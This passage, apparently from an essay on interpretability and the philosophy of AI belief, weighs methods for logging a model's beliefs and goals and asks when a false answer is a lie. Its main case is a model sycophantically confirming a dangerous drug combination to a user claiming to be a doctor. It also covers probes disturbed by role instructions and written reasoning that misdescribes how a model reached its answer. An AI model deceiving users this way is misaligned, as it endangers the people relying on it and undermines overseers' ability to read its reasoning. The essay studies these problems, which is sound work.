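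Chalmers suggests logging *generalised* propositional attitudes to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that the room be at 70, though few people would say that it believes or wants anything. The contents need not resemble sentences and could include something like a map. Engineers can log such attitudes without settling whether a system has a mind, but the log would not show that the system has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

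Chalmers assesses four existing methods as steps towards a log.

| Method | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Locates and changes a single fact | Handles one fact at a time, and changes often fail to carry over to other wordings |
| Probes | Read a chosen proposition from activations | Researchers must choose the proposition and know when it is true |
| Sparse autoencoders | Can reveal features nobody thought to look for | Find mostly concepts, not whole propositions |
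| Written reasoning | Already consists of sentences, sometimes including goals and probabilities | Can leave out or misdescribe what led to the answer |

In causal tracing, researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupt the activations for the tower's name, so it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations in one place at a time to find where this brings back the answer. By changing the weights there, they can make the model place the tower in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But the altered model does not name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". Slocum and colleagues found much the same weakness in a newer editing method.

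The first two methods apply mainly to belief, and Chalmers finds it unclear whether autoencoders pick out goals or probabilities. This is a serious gap in a log meant to show what a system is trying to do. Written reasoning is the most natural source for goals, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that it had become a weaker guide to how leading models reach their answers.

### Who is the believer?

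If a model says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, whether it has contradicted itself depends on what the believer is. One candidate is the model as defined by its weights. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts in a model by training, and those facts persisted in every new conversation, which fits this view.

Another candidate is a single conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the view that each session produces a separate agent, so that one may want to win at chess while another has no interest in the game. Two sessions can then disagree just as two people can. The view also explains how a user's words can change one session's judgements without affecting the others. But on this view, the agreement of all the sessions about Paris is a coincidence unless they inherit that belief from the weights. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest a mixture, since separate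 runs of a model tended to share a view of a case but could move away from it as they reasoned.

The believer could also be a *persona*, a character that the model presents. A model playing a doctor in 1850 may insist that bad air causes cholera. The character believes this, but we wouldn't attribute the belief to the model, just as we wouldn't attribute it to an actor playing the same part. The helpful assistant that users normally meet is a harder case, because it is also a character that fine-tuning taught the model to produce. If the same internal state tracks the truth whichever character the model plays, and affects what each character says, there is good reason to attribute beliefs to something behind the characters.

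Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired the instruction with true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies, because these broke the instruction. A probe that tracked truth would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked obedience to the instruction close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, so they seem to have tracked neither. The role had disturbed the probes' readings, which counts against the view that these probes detect a belief the model keeps whatever role it plays.

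### When is a false answer a lie?

Suppose a model correctly tells most people who ask that two drugs are dangerous together. A user then says he is a doctor and that he thinks the drugs are safe together. He asks the model to confirm this, and it does. Lying is usually defined as saying something you believe to be false, normally in order to mislead. Whether the model lied therefore depends on what it believed when it answered.

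An interpretationist who considers all the model's conversations will notice that it nearly always warns people about these drugs. The best interpretation may be that it believes they are dangerous but wants to please the user, which makes the answer a lie. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that apparent instability might generally be evidence of lying in this way. If the believer exists only within this conversation, the best interpretation may be that the model believed what a doctor told it, in which case its answer was an honest mistake.

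A realist will look for an internal state that marks the answer as false. Ying and colleagues count sycophantic answers as lies because the model answered differently without the user's claims, so they count a probe as failing when it does not flag them. But if the user had persuaded the model, the probe was right not to flag the answer. One can test this by asking, in the same conversation, for a treatment plan that includes both drugs. If the model schedules them many hours apart or adds checks for the dangerous reaction, it is still relying on the belief that the combination is dangerous.

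The answer could hardly be a lie on the definition that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use, because whatever representation guided the model towards "safe" would count as its belief. The same is true if we measure belief by what the model is likely to say. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's degree of belief as

P(agreeing) / [P(agreeing) + P(disagreeing)]

when asked whether something is so. If the model would agree that the drugs are safe with a probability of 0.6, disagree with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They acknowledge that this measure does not work for a model that has learned to lie.

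Hofweber and colleagues would say that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs and so cannot lie, however misleading its answers are. Those who think that all original content depends on consciousness would say the same of any model that isn't conscious.

The disagreement affects how developers should correct the model. If the doctor's opinion persuaded the model, they should train it to give less weight to what users say about their own expertise. If the model still treated the drugs as dangerous while calling them safe, teaching it more medicine would not help, and the developers would need to stop rewarding it for agreeing with people.
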